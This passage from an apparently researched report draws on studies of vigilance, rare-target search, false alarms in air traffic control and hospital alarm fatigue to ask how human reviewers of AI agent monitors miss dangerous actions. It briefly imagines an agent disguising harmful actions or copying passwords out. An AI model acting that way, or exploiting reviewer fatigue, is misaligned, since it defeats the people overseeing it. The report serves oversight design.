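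No single account explains all the results. Breaks are still sensible for agent reviewers, because they should help whether a reviewer is overloaded or bored. Simplifying the work is less certain to help. Cutting an alert down to a one-line summary and two buttons relieves a reviewer who has too much to read, but it may make the job so repetitive that attention drifts.

Whether professionals show the same decline is also uncertain. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the decline is largely a product of laboratory experiments, which make people watch something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues, however, point to similar declines in studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. As an exception, they cite professionals reading mammograms, whose ability to detect signs of cancer did not fall during a session. Mammogram readers examine one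 case at a time with a great deal at stake, so their work is more like reviewing agent trajectories than watching a clock is.

### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare from the start, and time on watch cannot explain this. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed the effect in 2005 with a task loosely modelled on airport security. Participants searched cluttered displays of objects for a tool and said whether one was present. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

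In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many participants had seen the tool but pressed the wrong key, because answering "no" becomes a habit after hundreds of displays without a tool. They ran a similar search with 20 young adults and gave half of them a key for reversing their previous answer.

| Displays with a target | Missed: Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | Missed: Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | Missed: Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed |
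|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | 19% | 10% |
| 1% or 2% | 30% | 31% | 10% |

The rarest targets, shown in the bottom row, appeared in 1% of trials for Wolfe and colleagues and 2% for Fleck and Mitroff. Before corrections were counted, participants with the extra key missed 27% of these targets, nearly as many as participants without it. They then corrected most of these misses themselves. Participants without the key answered faster just before a miss than just before a detection. With ten people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large.

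Haste explains only part of the problem, because people still missed many rare targets when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) let them correct their responses in a search of more realistic X-ray images of luggage. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that when targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before calling an object a target and gave up sooner when they had not found one. Their ability to tell targets from other objects stayed the same.

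*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest synthesis so far, supports the shift in criterion. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets in 40% to 60% of displays and one with targets in 1% to 30%. When targets were rare, people's criterion became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect in psychology. The researchers found no reliable change in discrimination, and no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers.

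The average is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Most of the rare-target conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of displays. In the earlier example of a company whose agents take a million actions a day, only 0.2% of alerts were true, a lower rate than in almost any condition in the synthesis.

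In a mobile phone game, players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted these rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the result suggests that detection depends on how often each kind of target appears, as well as how often targets appear overall. A reviewer who regularly sees true alerts about deleted files could still overlook an agent copying passwords to an outside server.

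Evidence from real professional work is harder to get. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service, spread over nine months so that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily practice and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because radiologists may read more carefully when they know that researchers are checking their answers.

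Other medical studies found no such effect. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology experiment in which rarity did not significantly change accuracy. They suggest that pace may explain the difference, since a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray image, while their own participants answered in under three seconds. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

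### Frequent targets and feedback as a remedy

If rarity makes people too cautious, showing them more targets should help. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in a 2007 study, including making people slow down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one raised detection of rare targets. Participants did short bursts of searches in which targets were common, with feedback after each search, and then returned to rare targets without feedback. The bursts made them more willing to report a target, so false alarms rose too.

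The feedback has to come during the bursts of frequent targets. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every search whether they were right made the prevalence effect larger overall. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and people become even more reluctant to report a target. During a burst, the same feedback makes them more willing to report one. Mackworth's finding that feedback helped people on a long watch therefore does not mean that a company should tell its reviewers after each false alert that they were right to dismiss it.

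Without feedback, rarity can instead make people count more things as targets. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, participants judged whether dots were blue or purple, and they began to call some purple dots blue as blue ones became rare. Caruso and colleagues describe similar results in other sorting tasks, but in searches, withholding feedback usually shrinks the prevalence effect without reversing it. Reviewing agents involves both searching for the important command in a long trajectory and deciding whether an ambiguous action counts as dangerous. When dangerous actions are rare, reviewers could therefore miss obvious cases while treating more borderline ones as serious.

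Researchers have also scattered known targets through the work instead of grouping them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* did this in searches for a letter T among Ls, with feedback after each known target, and people missed fewer of the real targets. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the known targets. Test cases for agent reviewers may therefore need to cover many kinds of harm. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested adding known targets to a breast-screening task and found that this worked no better than the simpler measure of having two people screen each case.

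### Warnings that are often false

In the experiments above, people searched for targets on their own. People who work with a monitor also learn how far to trust its alerts. Shlomo Breznitz studied this in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In his experiments, he told people that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and later announced another. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. A single false warning could thus reduce the effect of the next one, although less fear does not prove that people would have failed to act.

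In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured how people acted on warnings that were sometimes false. Participants worked on a demanding computer task while a warning system went off occasionally, and 25%, 50% or 75% of its warnings were true. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the system's reliability, responding to roughly a quarter of the warnings when a quarter were true. The others tended to respond to all of them or none.

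This habit, called probability matching, is usually a poor strategy. Suppose a quarter of alerts are true and a miss is 50 times as bad as checking a false alert. If checking a false alert counts as 1 unit of loss, ignoring an alert has an expected loss of 12.5 units and checking it has an expected loss of 0.75, so the reviewer should check every one. A reviewer who matches checks only a quarter and, with no way to tell which are true, misses three quarters of the real dangers. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues described earlier, responding slowly to unreliable warnings was close to the best strategy, but people who match probabilities neglect warnings that are well worth checking.

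The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two kinds of trust in a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent. A low threshold produces more false alerts, which should mainly reduce compliance. A high threshold produces more misses, which should mainly reduce reliance, because people learn to check the raw information themselves.

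In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students keep a moving target centred on a screen while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid that missed failures seemed to affect only reliance, which is trusting that all is well when the aid is silent. An aid that gave false warnings reduced both reliance and compliance, which is responding when the aid gives a warning, and it hurt overall performance more than misses did. False warnings are easy to notice, so they may make people doubt the whole system.

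The lesson for agents depends on how much the reviewer can see. A programmer working beside a coding agent can respond to a poor monitor by reading more of the agent's commands. Someone who receives only the flagged trajectories from a million daily actions cannot do this and has to trust the monitor about the rest. For that person, false alerts can only weaken compliance with alerts, and misses will go unnoticed unless someone samples the unflagged trajectories.

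Ignoring some alerts also has benefits. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned them of nearby aircraft. As more of the warnings became false, the pilots complied with them less often but did better at the tracking task. A company that measures only how fast people answer alerts would miss any such improvement in their other work.

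Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies in 2007 to find how reliable an automated aid must be to help its users. Below a reliability of about 70%, people on average did worse with the aid than without it. This figure does not transfer directly to agent monitors as a minimum standard, because reliability here generally means the share of the aid's judgements that are correct, and the problems in these experiments were far more common than dangerous agent actions. The monitor in the earlier million-action example judges 99.6% of actions correctly, yet only one in 445 of its alerts is true, so a company could easily meet the 70% standard and still overwhelm its reviewers with false alerts.

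One remedy for distrust is to show how likely each alert is to be true. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested "likelihood alarms", which used colours or synthetic speech to indicate how probable a problem was. Participants did a tracking task while watching a numerical display for signals. The graded warnings could help them divide their attention and make better decisions, without necessarily adding to their mental load. This supports showing agent reviewers different levels of certainty instead of giving every alert the same label, provided that alerts at higher levels are more often true.

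### Air traffic controllers and the cry-wolf effect

The best evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers at work, who receive conflict alerts when two aircraft may come too close to each other. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts from actual operations. Of these, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. If there were a cry-wolf effect, controllers at centres with more false alerts should have responded more slowly to true ones or ignored them more often.

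Controllers at those centres did leave more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these were true alerts or that controllers responded later. Many controllers had changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. A conference version of the study, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covered five facilities and also found no link between false alerts and aircraft coming too close. With only five facilities to compare, the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

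These results also show why the number of unanswered alerts is a poor measure of fatigue. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers made no response to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at centres handling aircraft en route were nuisance alerts. They based the estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so it cannot be used as evidence that controllers ignored alerts they should have answered. The same problem arises if a company labels an alert false whenever a reviewer dismisses it.

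Air traffic controllers have two advantages over most agent reviewers. They watch the aircraft continuously, so an alert is a second check on a situation they already understand, and more than half of their alerts in the 2009 study were true. By contrast, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace, and experts judged all but two to be false. The reassuring results from Wickens and colleagues provide little evidence about controllers whose alerts are nearly all false, or about reviewers who first see an agent's work when an alert arrives.

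### From short tasks to agent trajectories

Because these experiments isolate causes, they give good reason to expect that rarity and false alerts will affect agent reviewers. They are much weaker evidence of how large the effects will be. A student learns the task in minutes, knows what the target looks like and loses nothing by missing it. An agent reviewer may read for several minutes before deciding, has to work out what the user wanted, and can ask a colleague. Reviewers' training and responsibility could reduce misses. But reviewers may see false alerts for months, rather than for a session of an hour or two, and a misbehaving agent might try to look harmless, which a tool in a picture does not do.

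The laboratory tasks also match some kinds of review better than others. Approval prompts that a user answers in a second or two have the same pace and yes-or-no choice as Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, so hasty answers are a plausible risk. A hasty approval may be impossible to correct, because the agent can run a command as soon as the user approves it. A pause before risky commands run might let users catch some of their mistakes, though these experiments didn't test that on agents. Offline review is slower and closer to radiology, where the evidence on the effect of rare targets is mixed.

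None of these experiments can provide the number missing from a model of reviewer capacity, such as how many alerts a person can examine before their accuracy falls, even for approval prompts. Anthropic's test with 1,053 people comes closer because it used agents' commands. Studies of nurses' response times show how professionals respond after years of frequent alarms.

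## Observation in hospitals: how often alarms sound and how staff respond

### How many alarms sound, and why so many are false

In March 2013, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, stored every alarm from the patient monitors in the medical centre's five adult intensive care units. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients over 31 days. Most were silent text messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

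Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. The false alarm rate was about 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, and 97% for one abnormally slow rhythm. A single patient produced 45% of all the alarms checked, so the overall rate may not represent a typical patient.

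Many alarms came from default limits that nobody had adjusted. One patient had a lasting irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's default limit was 130. The monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, nearly all about a condition the staff already knew of. Raising the limit to 150 and silencing the alarm for irregular rhythm would have stopped most of them. Nurses had also switched on the monitor's pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients who had pacemakers. Without that setting, the software can mistake a paced heartbeat for a dangerous one.

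Worn or badly attached electrodes explained few of the false alarms, since only about 9% came with a poor signal. In some other false alarms, a movement such as brushing teeth looked like a dangerous rhythm on most of the monitor's seven channels while another channel showed a normal heartbeat. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, the heartbeat was visible on at least one channel, but the monitor's software did not use that evidence. An agent monitor has the same fault if it flags a deletion that the user approved earlier in the same trajectory.

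Some correct alarms also signaled episodes that needed no treatment. After excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Delaying the alarm by 30 seconds would have prevented the other 93% of alarms, but all 12 long episodes were life-threatening, and Drew and colleagues considered that delay too extreme.

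Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, gathered 24 observational studies, including the San Francisco one. The share of alarms that were actionable ranged from less than 1% to 36%:

| Setting | Actionable alarms |
|---|---|
| Adult intensive care | under 1% to 26% |
| Adult wards | 20% to 36% |
| Children's intensive care | 3% to 13% |
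| Children's ward (one study) | 1% |
| Recovery room, adults and children (one study) | 17% |

The studies used different definitions and methods, and only four of the 24 met the reviewers' standard for a low risk of bias, so the differences between settings may not be real. A newer review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), reports similar results for intensive care, where earlier studies found that about 72% to 99% of alarms were non-actionable. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less.

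An alarm that calls for no action can still be useful, so counting all such alarms as waste overstates the problem. The nursing researcher Ruppel points out in *AJCC Article*, a news item from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, that intensive care nurses may use alarms to follow changes in a patient's condition.

According to *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, children's wards average 42 to 155 alarms per monitored patient per day, but 9% to 25% of patients produce most of them. A company could check whether a few agents or projects produce most of its alerts before it changes the threshold for every agent.

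### Nurses' response times on video

Video can show how staff respond to alarms, which alarm counts cannot. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) mounted up to six small cameras in each patient's room at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses for 210 hours, with half the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. Reviewers judged 12.9% of the intensive care alarms and 1.0% of the ward alarms actionable.

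The researchers timed only alarms that could signal danger and sounded when no clinician was in the room. They stopped timing when the nurse came in or looked through a door or window. For each alarm they timed, they also counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. Times in the table are in minutes.

| Setting | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Half answered within | Three quarters answered within | Response time in statistical model |
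|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

The modelled times rise steadily in both settings, but the raw times on the ward do not. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, ward nurses answered half the alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than after fewer than 30. But the slow responses became much slower, and a quarter of responses took nearly an hour or longer. An average response time would hide much of this, so a company that times its reviewers should also look at the slowest responses.

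The study was small, with only 27 alarms in the highest group in intensive care, and the differences between the middle and highest groups could be due to chance. Bonafide and colleagues also had too few nurses to adjust for how sick the patients were or how busy the nurses were. The hospital's system may also have slowed responses, because it sent most alarms to the nurse's phone with only a room number and the word "monitor".

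The same group then ran a larger study, filming 100 patients and 38 nurses on one unit for 551 hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives the results. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about 0.4%. This time the researchers could adjust for several factors at once, and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer predicted how quickly nurses responded. Other circumstances did:

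| Circumstance | Response time, minutes | Comparison, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | 10.4 for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 | 10.6 with more than two |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 | 8.8 with a year or more |
| Patient with complex medical needs | 5.3 | 11.1 for other patients |
| Earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 | 10.7 if none had |
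| No family in the room | 6.3 | 11.7 with family present |

*How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, also reports that responses became slightly slower with each hour of a shift and that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. The researchers conclude that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter. That is encouraging, but it is based on at most 50 alarms, and an average can hide a dangerous delay.

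Besides the 2015 video study, Paine and colleagues identified only one study that had compared alarm load with response time, and the effect was small. In that study, on an adult orthopaedic ward, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses took about 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to those with the fewest. Exposure to false alarms in particular made no difference to response time.

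*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) examined 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. Confirmation took one second longer for every 128 extra alarms an hour when the alarm was high-severity, and for about every five extra when it was low-severity. The two busier departments had about 120 alarms an hour, so if these trends held, doubling that load would add about one second for a high-severity alarm and 25 seconds for a low-severity one. Staff appear to have kept responding quickly to high-severity alarms by letting low-severity ones wait. However, confirming an alarm doesn't prove that anyone examined the patient.

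### Drug warnings and repeated reminders

Hospitals and clinics also use software that warns doctors about problems with a prescription, such as a bad interaction between two drugs. The warning appears while the doctor is writing the order, and the doctor can accept it or override it with a click. These warnings resemble an agent's approval prompt much more than bedside alarms do, because the person is busy with another task and can easily dismiss them.

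Doctors override most of these warnings. A 2006 review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) put the share at 49% to 96%. Many overrides are justified, since the doctor may know something about the patient that the software does not. A high override rate can therefore mean that staff are careless or that the warnings are poor.

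Ancker and colleagues studied why clinicians stop accepting warnings, using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York. A typical clinician received about 4,200 reminders a year about recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due, and almost 1,000 drug warnings. Clinicians accepted about one reminder in five and fewer than one drug warning in 100.

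One possible explanation was overload, meaning that clinicians have too much information to sort the useful warnings from the useless ones. Ancker and colleagues found that each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% fall in the likelihood of acceptance, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept about 14%. About a quarter of reminders were repeats for the same patient in the same year, and acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in that share. The number of patients and visits made no difference, so being busy did not seem enough to cause the problem. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which a simple overload account does not predict. The researchers suspected that some unmeasured difference between patients was responsible.

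The other explanation was desensitisation, in which people respond less to a warning the longer they have been seeing it. This would make acceptance peak when a reminder is new and then decline. Of six new reminders with enough data, only the one for flu vaccination followed that pattern, and its decline may have occurred because patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to messages about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

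Cutting repeated alerts is promising whichever account is right. Once a clinician had overridden a reminder, the chance of overriding it again for the same patient was 88%, and for drug warnings it was 99.9%. The clinician had probably already considered the matter and had no reason to change the decision. An agent monitor could likewise avoid prompting a user about the same command several times in a session, although it would have to prompt again if the command's target or the circumstances changed.

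The most informative studies separate justified overrides from mistaken ones. In one that Ancker and colleagues describe, experts reviewed patients' charts to find drug warnings that clinicians should not have overridden. The only factor associated with these mistakes was the number of less important warnings that appeared at the same time. This is better evidence of harm than a raw override rate because it shows that clinicians dismissed warnings they needed.

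### A sepsis model and its many warnings

Models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, may be the hospital software most like an agent monitor. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, makes one that gives every patient a risk score from 0 to 100, updates it every 15 minutes, and triggers a warning when the score exceeds the hospital's threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version after its release in 2018. Several outside evaluations then found that it was poor at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not.

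Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. To compare sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The model's positive predictive value was then 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version at the same sensitivity.

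At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 visits in the analysis involved sepsis. The model flagged about 25 of them and missed 16, and it flagged about 160 visits without sepsis. To reach the same sensitivity, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, even though each site had tuned the model on its own past patients. A threshold copied from one hospital to another could miss far more cases or produce far more warnings than expected. Companies that use the same agent monitor on different kinds of work could have the same problem.

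These figures include each patient only once, but staff may see several warnings about the same patient. Wong and colleagues therefore also counted every score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours. The predictive value fell to between 2% and 4%. Depending on the hospital, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within that time. The researchers recommend silencing repeated warnings to reduce the load.

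Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap in 31,951 hospital stays. The predictive value was 14.5% per patient and 4% per prediction. The model scored a case of sepsis higher than a case without it 86% of the time when they used each patient's highest score, and 62% of the time when they used every score (chance is 50%). A company can likewise make an agent monitor look better by counting whole trajectories when its reviewers receive an alert for each action.

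### Fatigue, habit or a reasonable guess

Researchers disagree about what a slow response to an alarm means. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence on how closely it follows the number of alarms. The descriptions that Michels and colleagues collected include both desensitisation, in which a nurse barely notices an alarm, and scepticism towards the alarm system, in which the nurse notices the alarm but decides that it is probably false.

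Questionnaires do not resolve this. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), 70 German nurses completed a standard alarm fatigue questionnaire. Scores did not differ significantly between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, although more exposure should mean more fatigue. With so few nurses, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. In a 2024 survey, *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, three factors predicted fatigue scores, and loss of trust after false alarms had the largest coefficient. The whole model explained only 22% of the variation. If fatigue scores partly reflect distrust, they measure nurses' opinions of the equipment as well as their fatigue.

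Some researchers avoid the term "alarm fatigue". Patient Safety Solutions' *Alarm Fatigue Better or Worse?* (2024) describes a survey of almost 4,000 nurses at 213 hospitals in New York and Illinois. The researchers used the term "alarm burden" because they had asked nurses whether they felt overwhelmed, interrupted or slow to respond, and had not observed their responses. People can also ignore warnings without feeling tired. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one hospital worker said that the computer's alerts caused no fatigue because staff did not rely on them.

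Researchers offer at least three explanations for why staff respond slowly to alarms. According to *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), which draws on interviews with intensive care nurses, nurses become overloaded when alarms demand more energy and support than they have, and this overload comes and goes as conditions change. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (2026) emphasises that after thousands of alarms that needed no action, staff assume out of habit that the next one is harmless. Bonafide and colleagues suggest a more deliberate process, in which nurses judge how likely an alarm is to be serious from what they know about the alarm and the patient.

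The video studies best fit the explanation that nurses judge which alarms are urgent. Nurses responded quickly to alarms for lethal rhythms and to patients who had already needed help, which general tiredness would not explain. Tiredness may still play a part, since responses slowed during the shift. Workload matters too, because a nurse with three patients may respond slowly just because they are with another patient.

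If 50 of 11,745 alarms are actionable, a nurse who assumes that any given alarm is harmless will be right 99.6% of the time, but the assumption can still be dangerous. By the threshold formula, checking an alarm at once is worthwhile if missing a real problem does more than about 234 times as much harm as a needless trip. Missing a cardiac arrest certainly does, but missing a passing dip in blood oxygen may not. Nurses who can tell these cases apart can safely let some alarms wait, but an agent reviewer can't do this if every alert has the same vague label.

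### Why the link between exposure and delay does not settle the cause

The 2015 video study found that nurses responded more slowly after many non-actionable alarms, but the alarms may not have caused the delay. A lively child who keeps kicking a sensor loose will set off many alarms, and a nurse who knows this has good reason not to hurry. Severity of illness is another possible cause. Paine and colleagues list a 2003 study of a cardiac unit in which nurses who had sicker patients and a smaller share of valid alarms responded more slowly, so it is hard to tell which slowed them.

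Slow responses could also cause heavy alarm exposure, rather than result from it. A loose sensor keeps setting off alarms until someone fixes it. If a nurse is slow to arrive, for whatever reason, the alarms will pile up, and the next alarm will appear to follow heavy exposure. An offline monitor could produce the same pattern by repeatedly flagging an agent that nobody has stopped.

The 2017 study adjusted for many of these differences and found no link between response time and recent exposure to non-actionable alarms, which weakens the case that such alarms slow nurses down within hours. It is weaker evidence about harm that builds up over years, because all but the newest nurses had probably heard many thousands of alarms before filming began, and comparing one two-hour period with another cannot detect a habit they all share. Nurses in their first year responded twice as fast as the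 others. Long exposure could explain that difference, but so could beginners' greater caution or experienced staff's better judgement.

Medical Xpress (2017) reports that one project cut alarms from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour, but response times had not improved four months later. If recent alarms were the main cause of slow responses, the cut should have made responses faster. Habits may take longer than four months to change, or the remaining alarms may have been no more likely to matter than before.

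Companies that run agents can test how false alerts affect reviewers more directly than hospitals can test how false alarms affect staff. They could randomly give some reviewers more false alerts than others, add the same known dangerous trajectories to every queue, and compare how many each group catches and how quickly. Random assignment would make it unlikely that differences in the agents or the reviewers' other work explain the result.

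## Hospital trials of new thresholds, delays, tiers and routing

Hospitals have rarely assigned alarm settings at random. More often, one unit changes its settings and counts alarms before and after. The number may drop for other reasons, such as healthier patients or staff who take more care while a project is running. Fewer alarms can also mean that staff miss emergencies the old settings would have caught. The most useful studies therefore have a comparison group and record what happens to patients.

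### Limits and defaults

A bedside monitor uses default limits until someone changes them. With wider limits, small deviations no longer set off an alarm.

Graham and Cvach (2010), in *Monitor alarm fatigue*, describe a project on a progressive care unit, which treats patients who need closer watching than an ordinary ward provides. Staff adjusted the monitors' default settings, nurses learned to set limits and alarm levels for each patient, and a software change made critical alarms easier to hear. Critical alarms fell by 43%. The unit made all these changes in one project, so nobody can tell which of them reduced the alarms. Paine and colleagues note that the study reported no statistical test or safety outcome.

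Cvach later helped lead a programme across Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. The AAMI Foundation's *Using Data to Drive Alarm System Improvement Efforts* (2012) describes how the team reviewed about 300 alarm settings with the nurses and doctors in charge of each unit. For each alarm, the team asked, "When this alarm goes off, what do you do?" If the answer was "nothing", they usually turned off the sound and left a message on the screen. On six units, alarms per bed per day fell by 24% to 74%. The question quickly finds non-actionable alarms, but staff would also answer "nothing" about an alarm they were wrong to ignore.

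Whalen and colleagues (2014) described a Boston Medical Center project that removed some alarms and upgraded others. According to *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* (Linson, 2014), the hospital had found that monitors gave only warning-level alarms before some life-threatening heart rhythms. It raised these warnings to crisis level, which requires immediate action, and removed many lower-level alarms that did not require it. Nurses also adjusted alarm limits for individual patients.

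The method included the upgrade because the warning level had mixed urgent problems with trivial ones. Silencing the whole level would have lost the early signs of dangerous rhythms, and leaving it alone would have meant staff still had to pick out the few warnings that mattered. After the change, an audible alarm was supposed to mean that someone had to act.

Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue* reports that alarms on the 24-bed cardiac unit fell from 88,000 a week to 10,000. Paine and colleagues report no increase in adverse events, although the study had no comparison group. When the hospital extended the changes to all its medical and surgical units, alarms fell from 1 million a week to 400,000. In PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*, the hospital's head of clinical engineering says that staff also responded more to the remaining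 alarms, but this is a manager's impression, which is weaker evidence than timed responses.

Wider limits can also delay help that patients need. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1997), in *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia*, randomly assigned patients recovering from surgery to monitors that sounded when blood oxygen saturation fell below 90% (320 patients) or below 85% (327 patients). Paine and colleagues report that the 85% limit produced 61% fewer alarms, but 6% of patients in that group had truly low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% in the 90% group. Nurses probably stepped in earlier when the alarm sounded earlier, for instance by giving oxygen. The figures do not show whether the longer episodes caused lasting injury.

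Other limits may be safer to change. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* lists a study by Clemenson and Tellson in which staff adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15%. Non-actionable alarms fell by 43%, and patient safety was not compromised. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies changed limits on different measurements by different amounts.

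### Delays

A delay makes the monitor wait before it sounds, so a brief dip in a patient's oxygen that recovers within that time sets off no alarm. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman also calculated what a 15-second delay would have done for the patients with the 90% limit. It would have reduced alarms by about as much as the 85% limit did, but it would have delayed alarms for sudden, severe falls in oxygen.

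Delays and lower limits hold back different alarms. Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation settles at 87%. With a limit of 90% and a 15-second delay, the alarm sounds after 15 seconds, but with a limit of 85% it never sounds. If saturation instead drops from 95% to 70% within a few seconds, the alarm sounds almost immediately with the 85% limit, but 15 seconds late with the delay. A delay therefore suits problems that often resolve themselves and are not very dangerous in the meantime.

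Researchers can test many combinations of thresholds and delays on stored data without putting patients at risk. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* did this with 44,900 hours of oxygen readings from 962 patients. Moving from a 90% limit with a 15-second delay to an 88% limit with a 25-second delay would have cut alarms by 62%. The stored readings reflect whatever nurses did at the time, so they can't show how patients would have fared if nurses had heard fewer alarms.

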